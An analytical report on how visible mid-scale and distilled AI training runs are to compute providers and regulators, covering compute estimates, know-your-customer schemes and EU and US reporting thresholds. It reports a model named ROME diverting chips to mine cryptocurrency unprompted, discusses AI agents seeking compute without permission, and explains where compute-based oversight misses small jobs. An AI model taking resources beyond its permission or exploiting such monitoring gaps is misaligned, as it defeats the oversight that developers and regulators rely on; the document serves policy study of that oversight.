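# Visibility of mid-scale AI training runs to cloud providers and regulators

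## What it means for a training run to be visible

An AI training run is visible to the extent that outsiders can find out it is happening. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. Most developers do not own enough of these chips, so they rent them from a compute provider, either a big cloud such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services or a smaller specialist firm. The provider bills for the time, the machines produce power and temperature readings, and in some jurisdictions the developer must notify the government. Since 2023, researchers and governments have tried to build oversight of AI development on these kinds of traces.

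Mid-scale training runs, of roughly 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, have drawn much less attention than the largest runs, which produce each new generation of leading models. Yet a mid-scale run can produce a capable model if that model learns from a stronger one. Whether a cloud provider or regulator would see such a run depends on its size, who is running it, and what counts as seeing it.

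### Training compute, teachers and students

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how far the model's predictions fall from the right answer, and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of words, and every adjustment costs a great many multiplications and additions. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total over the whole run is the model's training compute. The amount follows from the hardware:

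training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. Cloud providers usually bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour, and this run would use about 130 million of them. A run of 10^23 FLOP on the same chips would use a thousandth as many.

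Distillation can produce a capable model without a training run of the largest size. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a strong one, the teacher. Hinton and colleagues described the technique in 2015. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that developers of language models usually collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, and train the student on the resulting pairs. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and not just its text, it also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student learns how to break a problem into steps as well as what the answer is.

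Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports about 1.2 million chip-hours for training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch and about 622 for its distilled counterpart, nearly 2,000 times less. The smaller figure almost certainly omits the distilled model's earlier training on general text, because 622 chip-hours is enough to refine an existing model but hardly enough to build a good one from scratch. It also omits the teacher's own training. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a related complaint in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called the $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had quoted for training misleading because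 it left out the true cost of data taken from American models.

Those costs belong in a comparison of budgets but not in an estimate of what a provider could see, because only the student's own run takes place on the rented chips. The other work was done earlier or on other people's machines.

### Who might be running the job

The simplest case is a company that trains a student model openly. It has a registered name, a contract with its provider and lawyers who read the rules, and it must file a report once a run passes the legal threshold. Visibility then means that someone could check the report against other evidence, or notice that it was never filed. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that outsiders often had to rely on what AI companies reported about themselves, and that the companies had growing incentives to obscure the results. Distillation is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic,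 which develops the Claude models, points out in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the expensive training and may need only a short training run to adapt it. Someone who takes only the model's outputs without permission still has to train another model on them. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of taking outputs from Claude. By its count, they drew more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic is an interested party, but NSA, CISA and FBI make much the same accusation against those companies and also name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

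MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three that Anthropic described, at over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. As evidence, it cites data about the requests, indicators from the infrastructure behind them and MiniMax's public product roadmap, but nothing from the chips used to train the student. So at least one student run was detected while it was still under way, but through requests to the teacher model.

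An AI system might also use computing power without its developer's permission. This would most likely be an agent, a model that can run code and operate other software. It could start a job on machines it already has access to, or try to get access to others.

Such a system has no legal identity of its own. People have legal standing from birth and companies acquire it by registering, but a software agent can't get it either way. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent therefore cannot use traditional financial services or enter a binding agreement unless a legal entity sponsors it. Even a shell company set up for the purpose depends on human directors or beneficiaries. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register through a new kind of entity, the "A-corp", and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials much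 as banks check customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers full legal personhood, under which an agent could sue and be sued, and would need assets that a court could seize.

For now, an AI system that needs chips has to rent them in somebody else's name or use chips that somebody else has already rented. A check on the customer would turn up a real person or company, possibly one that knows nothing about the job. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) listed identity checks among the few remaining obstacles to models copying themselves across machines, and noted that models could already start up cloud servers. That assessment of models' skills dates from August 2025, and such skills have improved quickly, but better skills would not give a system a legal identity.

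### Recorded, noticed, reported

"Visible" can mean that a trace of the job exists, that someone has noticed it, or that someone has acted on it. Because one often happens without the next, each needs its own term.

A run is *recorded* if it leaves a trace that someone could consult later, such as an invoice, a log or a series of power readings. It is *noticed* if a person or a program flags the trace as needing explanation, which requires comparing it with something, such as what the customer declared or a normal week's usage. It is *reported or stopped* if whoever noticed it tells an authority or ends the job, which requires someone with a duty to report it or the power to switch off the machines.

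A training job on rented chips is almost certain to leave a record. Heim and colleagues found that providers already log which hardware a customer requested and how many hours it ran, because they bill on that basis, and judged these data very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. They also point out that keeping these records requires no active processing. A provider can therefore hold a complete billing record of a training run without ever asking what the customer was doing. The record may still help investigators after something has gone wrong. When a developer uses its own chips, a record probably exists too, but the developer itself holds it.

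*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent model named ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the developers' own training servers. The team first treated this as a conventional incident, such as a misconfigured control or an outside intrusion, but the violations kept recurring with no clear pattern in time. Engineers eventually matched the firewall's timestamps against their system data and training logs, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. Among other things, the model had diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

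The case involved mining cryptocurrency, not training a student model, so it does not directly test whether anyone would notice an unauthorised training run. It does show how long a team can take to explain activity on its own servers, even when the logs already contain the explanation. Network traffic triggered the alarm, and a job whose traffic the firewall did not flag might have run for longer. An identity check on the customer would have found nothing wrong, because the account belonged to the team.

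### The proposal to watch through compute providers

The fullest early plan for using providers' records for oversight was *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023). Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where banks must by law identify their customers, look harder at the risky ones and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to place comparable duties on companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

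Egan and Heim's scheme starts from a threshold in total FLOP, which the government would set and revise. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and converts them into FLOP, without looking at the customer's code or data. Warnings might go off at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crosses it, the provider asks for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and government identity numbers, and checks them against official registries. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for. The provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile and cuts off anyone who reaches the threshold without passing the checks. In a footnote, Egan and Heim extend the argument to AI systems that seek out computing power for themselves, saying that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

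Banking is also an example of how a legal duty to report can have little effect until it is enforced. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

Egan and Heim deliberately suggested a high threshold, at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the day, and expected it to catch only "a handful of models". They knew that some smaller, specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but left those to other safeguards because they thought monitoring every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They also expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or far above it, with few borderline cases. This split makes the scheme cheap to run, and it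 puts a typical student run in the lower group, which the scheme was designed to leave alone.

The choice rests on the premise that models trained with more computation can do more. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the threshold might have to fall over time as training becomes more efficient. Distillation is one reason to lower it, because the student model benefits from the teacher model's computation, which isn't counted in the student's total.

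Heim and colleagues widened the plan in March 2024. They proposed four regulatory roles for providers and assessed how well providers could perform each with the technology available then.

| Role | What the provider does | Assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects data centres and networks, and with them the models, against theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, too weak against well-resourced experts |
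| Record keeping | Collects and keeps data on customers and their usage | Highly feasible; providers already do it |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what type of job is running and how much compute it uses | Likely feasible for very large jobs; details of code and training data remain out of reach |
| Enforcing | Restricts or withdraws access to chips | Highly feasible for a whole account, not yet for a single model |

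Record keeping gives a job the first kind of visibility, and verification gives it the second. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to government as a separate matter. In many cases, they would have the provider keep its records and hand them over only when the law requires it.

Heim and colleagues also focused on frontier training. Their method of recognising training first filters jobs by scale, so a provider can ignore the vast majority of them, and their worked example uses the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold then in force in the United States. The small, middle and large student-training jobs used as examples from here on, at about 2×10^21, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, are between 100 and 50,000 times smaller than that threshold. Heim and colleagues saw some value in data from below the threshold, for instance in spotting worrying trends, but concluded that oversight through providers works best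 against risks from large-scale training and deployment. This is partly because very few customers can afford a frontier run, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. That advantage shrinks as the jobs get smaller and the customers more numerous.

Judging whether anyone would see a smaller job starts with its size, because most of the checks depend on it. The next things to consider are the reporting thresholds that bind developers, then what a provider must know about its customer, the provider's bills and usage records, and the readings from chips and power supplies. An unauthorised job inside a legitimate account must also be compared with the ordinary work around it.

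## Estimating the size of the job

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from two numbers: how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it will train on. Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which a program cuts text before training. The usual rule is

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the factor of six. Predicting the next token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working back from the error to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. A model that is only answering questions skips the second step, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

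The rule is approximate, and two exceptions matter for student models. First, "mixture of experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, has 30 billion parameters but activates 3 billion, so each training token takes about a tenth of the computation it would in an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts its reasoning scores level with those of QwQ-32B, an older model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters. Second, the rule omits the computation needed to compare each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-32B, this increases the total by roughly half when training texts run to 32,000 tokens, as long chains of reasoning can.

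### Three example jobs

The small job is to fine-tune (further train) a 32-billion-parameter model with freely downloadable weights on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's output. That takes 6 × 32 billion × 10 billion, or about 2×10^21 FLOP. People have probably collected datasets of this size already. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in the three campaigns against Claude would supply 10 billion tokens if they averaged 625 tokens each.

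The middle job trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^23 FLOP. The large job trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. Either job is large enough to train a student model from scratch or to heavily retrain an existing model. Qwen's developers have already generated text on this scale, using earlier models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for training Qwen3.

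Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, one chip-hour delivers about 1.4×10^18 FLOP, which gives these figures:

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2×10^21 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| H100 chip-hours | 1,350 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
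| Possible schedule | 64 chips for a day | 256 chips for 11 days | 1,024 chips for 27 days |
| Cost at $3.39 per chip-hour | $4,600 | $230,000 | $2.3 million |
| Cost at $5.97 per chip-hour | $8,100 | $400,000 | $4.0 million |

The 40% is an assumption, and at 20% every job would take twice the chip-hours. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 130 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP implies only a little over half as much useful work per chip-hour as the table does, but a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers could save up to half the chip-hours. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. The example jobs differ in size by factors of ten to fifty, so errors of this size would not cause one to be mistaken for another.

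Rental prices vary more than the hours do. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on a chip-rental company's site, gives a range of about $2 to $12 per chip-hour on demand and cites a market median near $3.39. The higher price in the table is Amazon's rate for H100s reserved and paid for in advance, as listed in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Customers who commit for longer pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, when on-demand chips of every type had sold out. Availability may therefore constrain the large job more than price does, because its developer has to find a thousand chips free for the same four weeks.

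### What published students took to train

The clearest published comparison comes from Qwen's developers, who trained one 8-billion-parameter student in two ways and counted the chip-hours. They started with a version already trained on text written by larger Qwen3 models. One copy then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The other copy went through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's.

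| | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Chip-hours for this stage | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the compute. It also widened the range of problems the student could solve. Given 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model solved 90.0% at least once. Distillation raised that figure to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

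If the chips were H100s running at the speed assumed above, 1,800 hours would be about 2.6×10^21 FLOP, close to the compute for the small job. But the hours cover only the last stage, and only mathematics and code. They exclude the first round of distillation and the much earlier pre-training, the initial training on general text. Qwen3's pre-training used 36 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six is about 1.7×10^24 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.9×10^24 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The student in the small job would already have been trained with more than 3,000 times as much compute as its new developer uses.

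A newer example is consistent with the estimate for the small job. *Glasseek* (2026), which presents a recipe for training agents that carry out long searches, reports fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B in about 15 hours on 16 chips, or 240 chip-hours. Scaled up to 32 billion parameters, the same run would take about 850 chip-hours. The student's run takes the same compute whether a teacher model or a person wrote the training data.

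There is less direct evidence for the middle and large jobs, because the published student models that took the least compute all start from a fully pre-trained model. The best-known early case of distilling a model during pre-training is DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Three per cent of the pre-training compute for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would be about 5×10^22 FLOP, half the compute of the middle job. This is only a loose guide, because DistilBERT handled much narrower tasks than current models do and its saving may not carry over to them.

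### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into a series of smaller open models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for several of them and for Qwen's own distilled models. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, was one of two teachers for the Qwen distilled models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Multi-IF |
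|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher, 671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 49.6 | 62.1 | 54.5 | 31.3 |
| R1 student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 27.8 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (teacher) | 85.7 | 81.5 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3 student, 14 billion | 79.3 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 student, 8 billion | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

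The 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored about seven points below its teacher, a model twenty times its size, on the 2024 mathematics exam and twenty points below it on the 2025 exam. DeepSeek released its students in January 2025, a few weeks before the 2025 exam, so they could not have trained on its questions. The 2024 scores probably overstate the students' ability.

Multi-IF tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns of conversation in eight languages. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored less than half as high as its teacher, while the Qwen students scored about as well as theirs or slightly better. The most likely explanation is that Qwen's developers trained their students on the teachers' ordinary conversational answers as well as their step-by-step reasoning. A student learns the skills its training prompts require, so a developer who wants only one skill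 can leave out prompts for the others.

A student model can outperform its teacher if the task is narrow enough. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter student that outperformed an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a family of logic puzzles about who is lying. The teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. The student's success on them is weak evidence of its ability on other tasks.

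A student's size limits what it can learn. Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model was distilled in the same way as the larger models and scored 27.9 on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.0. In the same report, small students' performance drops less in mathematics than in graduate-level science, which depends more on knowledge that a small model has less room to store. These scores date from May 2025, and newer teachers are much stronger, so a student trained today would have better outputs to learn from.

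### What the count leaves out

The sizes above cover one successful training run of the student. Someone also has to generate the teacher's outputs, and that work can cost more than the training. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the teacher, and training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the student. Generation therefore adds

(teacher's active parameters) ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

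to the bill, as a share of the student's own training. DeepSeek-R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token. With R1 as the teacher, generation would add about 39% to the small and large jobs and 154% to the middle one, whose student is smaller. The real cost in chip-hours is likely to be higher, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text than when they train. Discarded answers add to it as well. For one stage of Qwen3's training, its developers had a model write several answers to each question and threw out those that were wrong, repetitive or obvious guesses. A developer who keeps one answer in four pays four times as much for generation.

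If the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developer pays by the token and the teacher's provider runs the computation. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the small job's data would cost $100,000, more than twenty times the cost of training on it. The middle job's data would cost $20 million and the large job's $50 million. Jobs that large make more sense with an open-weight teacher on the developer's own rented chips, or with teacher output making up only part of the training text. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert notes that some developers also use a stronger model to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models this way, partly because they could not afford to and partly because the gain would be small.

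These estimates also leave out failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final run as "training compute". Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Distillation sometimes fails too. In the logic-puzzle experiments, a student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation improved at first, then collapsed midway and never caught up with its teacher.

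Reinforcement learning after distillation can take more compute than everything else in the job. *Glasseek*'s developers used 1,536 chip-hours for it, more than six times as many as for fine-tuning. If compute grows in proportion to model size, the 17,920 chip-hours in the Qwen comparison would come to about 72,000 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The next table adds three things to each example job: a reinforcement learning stage on Qwen's scale, teacher outputs from a model like R1, and one failed full-length run. It treats all the chips as H100s running at the speed assumed earlier.

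| Chip-hours | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training run | 1,350 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | 520 | 104,000 | 260,000 |
| One failed run | 1,350 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72,000 | 18,000 | 72,000 |
| Total | 75,000 | 256,000 | 1.7 million |
| Equivalent in FLOP | 1.1×10^23 | 3.7×10^23 | 2.4×10^24 |

The small job grows more than fiftyfold, almost entirely because of reinforcement learning, and becomes slightly larger than the middle job's basic run. With a lighter reinforcement learning stage on *Glasseek*'s scale, it would need about 5,500 extra chip-hours instead of 72,000. The large job grows about two and a half times. All three totals still stay below 10^25 FLOP. A developer can also skip reinforcement learning, the largest addition, since distillation produced the better student without it in Qwen's comparison.

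These extra stages can run separately and on different providers' chips, so the total compute may never appear on one bill. Whether the law counts the stages together, or includes the compute used to train the original open model, is a separate question.

### The jobs beside the largest runs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. There has probably been a larger one since. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By that figure, the large job is about a thousandth the size of the largest known run, the middle job a ten-thousandth, and the small job a five-hundred-thousandth.

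Some capable models come from smaller runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. A reply to the post points out that the strongest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

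For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twenty times as much as the large job. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP, the same as the large job.

Nobody has a full list of models at this level. In its projections of how many models will pass various compute thresholds, Epoch AI warns that well below the frontier, for instance at 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times as high. Outsiders also can't determine a distilled model's training compute from its test scores. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark results. A check on models of known size found that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The error would probably be larger for a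 distilled model, because its scores depend heavily on compute used for the teacher model.

The gap between the example jobs and the frontier is also widening. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, by late 2027 the large job will use a five-thousandth of the compute of the largest run.

### How fast the requirement is falling

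A job of fixed size can also produce a better model each year, as developers find more efficient methods and better data. Researchers measure this progress by the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and their estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the fall at two- to sixfold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in early 2026 and gave a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies that the compute needed halves every two months.

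Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. MIRI picks a level of capability, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and measures how steeply the compute falls from one to the next. A reader replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute, so almost any successor looks like a large improvement. The objection is strong if the aim is to measure how quickly the best methods improve. It matters less to someone watching students, who wants to know how soon others can match an existing model with less compute, however inefficient the original was.

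A second dispute is over where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the Transformer design, which nearly all language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as runs get larger. In Ho's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that pattern holds, smaller jobs gain less than frontier runs. Ho calculates a yearly improvement of only 2.23 times at 10^23 FLOP, the scale of the middle job. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

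Ho thinks better data, including text written by other models, explains much of the rest. Small jobs can also benefit from better data, but this gain overlaps with distillation, so multiplying the savings from distillation by the full yearly rate would count some of the progress twice. However, some published estimates try to exclude distilled models, and these may understate how fast requirements fall for a developer with access to a good teacher model.

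The rate determines how long it takes for a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP to come within reach of the large job, a hundredfold reduction:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's calculation at 10^23 FLOP | 2.23 times | 5.7 years |
| Study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2 years |
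| MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 years |

Egan and Heim gave this decline as their reason for lowering their threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a further consequence, which is that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough, oversight based on compute would probably stop working altogether.

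## Checking the job against reporting thresholds

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that place duties on AI developers based on how much compute they use for training. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP in the three states, while the EU has thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25. All three example jobs use less than 10^25 FLOP. The large job passes 10^23 if it trains a model from scratch, but at that level a developer only has to prepare documents and publish some of them, and does not have to tell a regulator that the run is happening.

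### The two lines in EU law

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties apply to the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins, since they have to allocate chips by then anyway, and to notify it at that point if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice gives the compute figure to two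 significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A regulator can therefore learn of a very large run before it starts. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A strong student model could qualify, but someone would first have to bring it to the Commission's attention, probably after its release.

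The 10^23 threshold comes from the guidelines, not the Act itself. The Commission uses it as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model generates text or speech, or turns text into images or video. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that a working paper had proposed 10^22. The European Commission explains that the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The small job would have fallen below even the lower threshold, at one fifth of that figure.

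The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes the first two duties. None of the four requires advance notice, so a run between the two thresholds leaves a record without anyone having to report it.

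The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 10^25 threshold may change, as a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed it as in force. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, student jobs will fall further below it.

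### One federal order and three state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. While it was in force, companies had to tell the government about any model above the threshold that they were developing or planning to develop, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

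States have since passed their own laws, starting with California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in March 2026, and Illinois with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as someone who has trained one or started to. They place further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

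| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same report; incidents within 72 hours | The same report; incidents within 72 hours |
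| Further duties of large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audits start in 2028 |
| Who receives the incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

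Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours in all three states.

Unlike the rescinded order, these laws do not require a developer to announce a training run. The transparency report is due when the developer releases the model to third parties. New York comes closest to requiring advance notice, because a large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years or when something material changes. The company does not have to disclose any particular run or its planned compute.

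### Conditions other than compute

The $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A company below it can still be a frontier developer that must file the basic transparency report and incident reports, but it is exempt from the requirements for the framework, the quarterly summaries, New York's disclosure statement and Illinois's audit. New York's main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also applies only to large frontier developers.

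A young company could therefore cross 10^26 FLOP with few duties and little risk in ignoring them. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would take 130 million chip-hours, which would cost about $440 million at $3.39 per chip-hour. A startup could pay for that with investors' money, which does not count as revenue.

The state laws also require the model to be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The EU's definition is similar. A student model trained for a single skill might fall outside both definitions, however much compute it took. But a general-purpose model fine-tuned on one subject usually keeps most of its other abilities, so it might still be covered.

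Whether these laws apply also depends on location. New York's law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The EU's duties apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, which the European Commission interprets to include internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that trains a student model elsewhere and keeps it out of the EU entirely has no duties to the Commission for that model.

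### What counts towards a student's total

A student model benefits from computation that other people paid for, so the amount counted toward a reporting threshold depends on how much of that computation the law includes along with the student's own.

| Compute spent on | EU, 10^25 line | EU, 10^23 line | The three states, 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training, including reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
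| Training the existing model that the student starts from | Yes | Separate rule for modified models | Probably |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | Yes, unless the outputs are public | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | No | No | Not mentioned |

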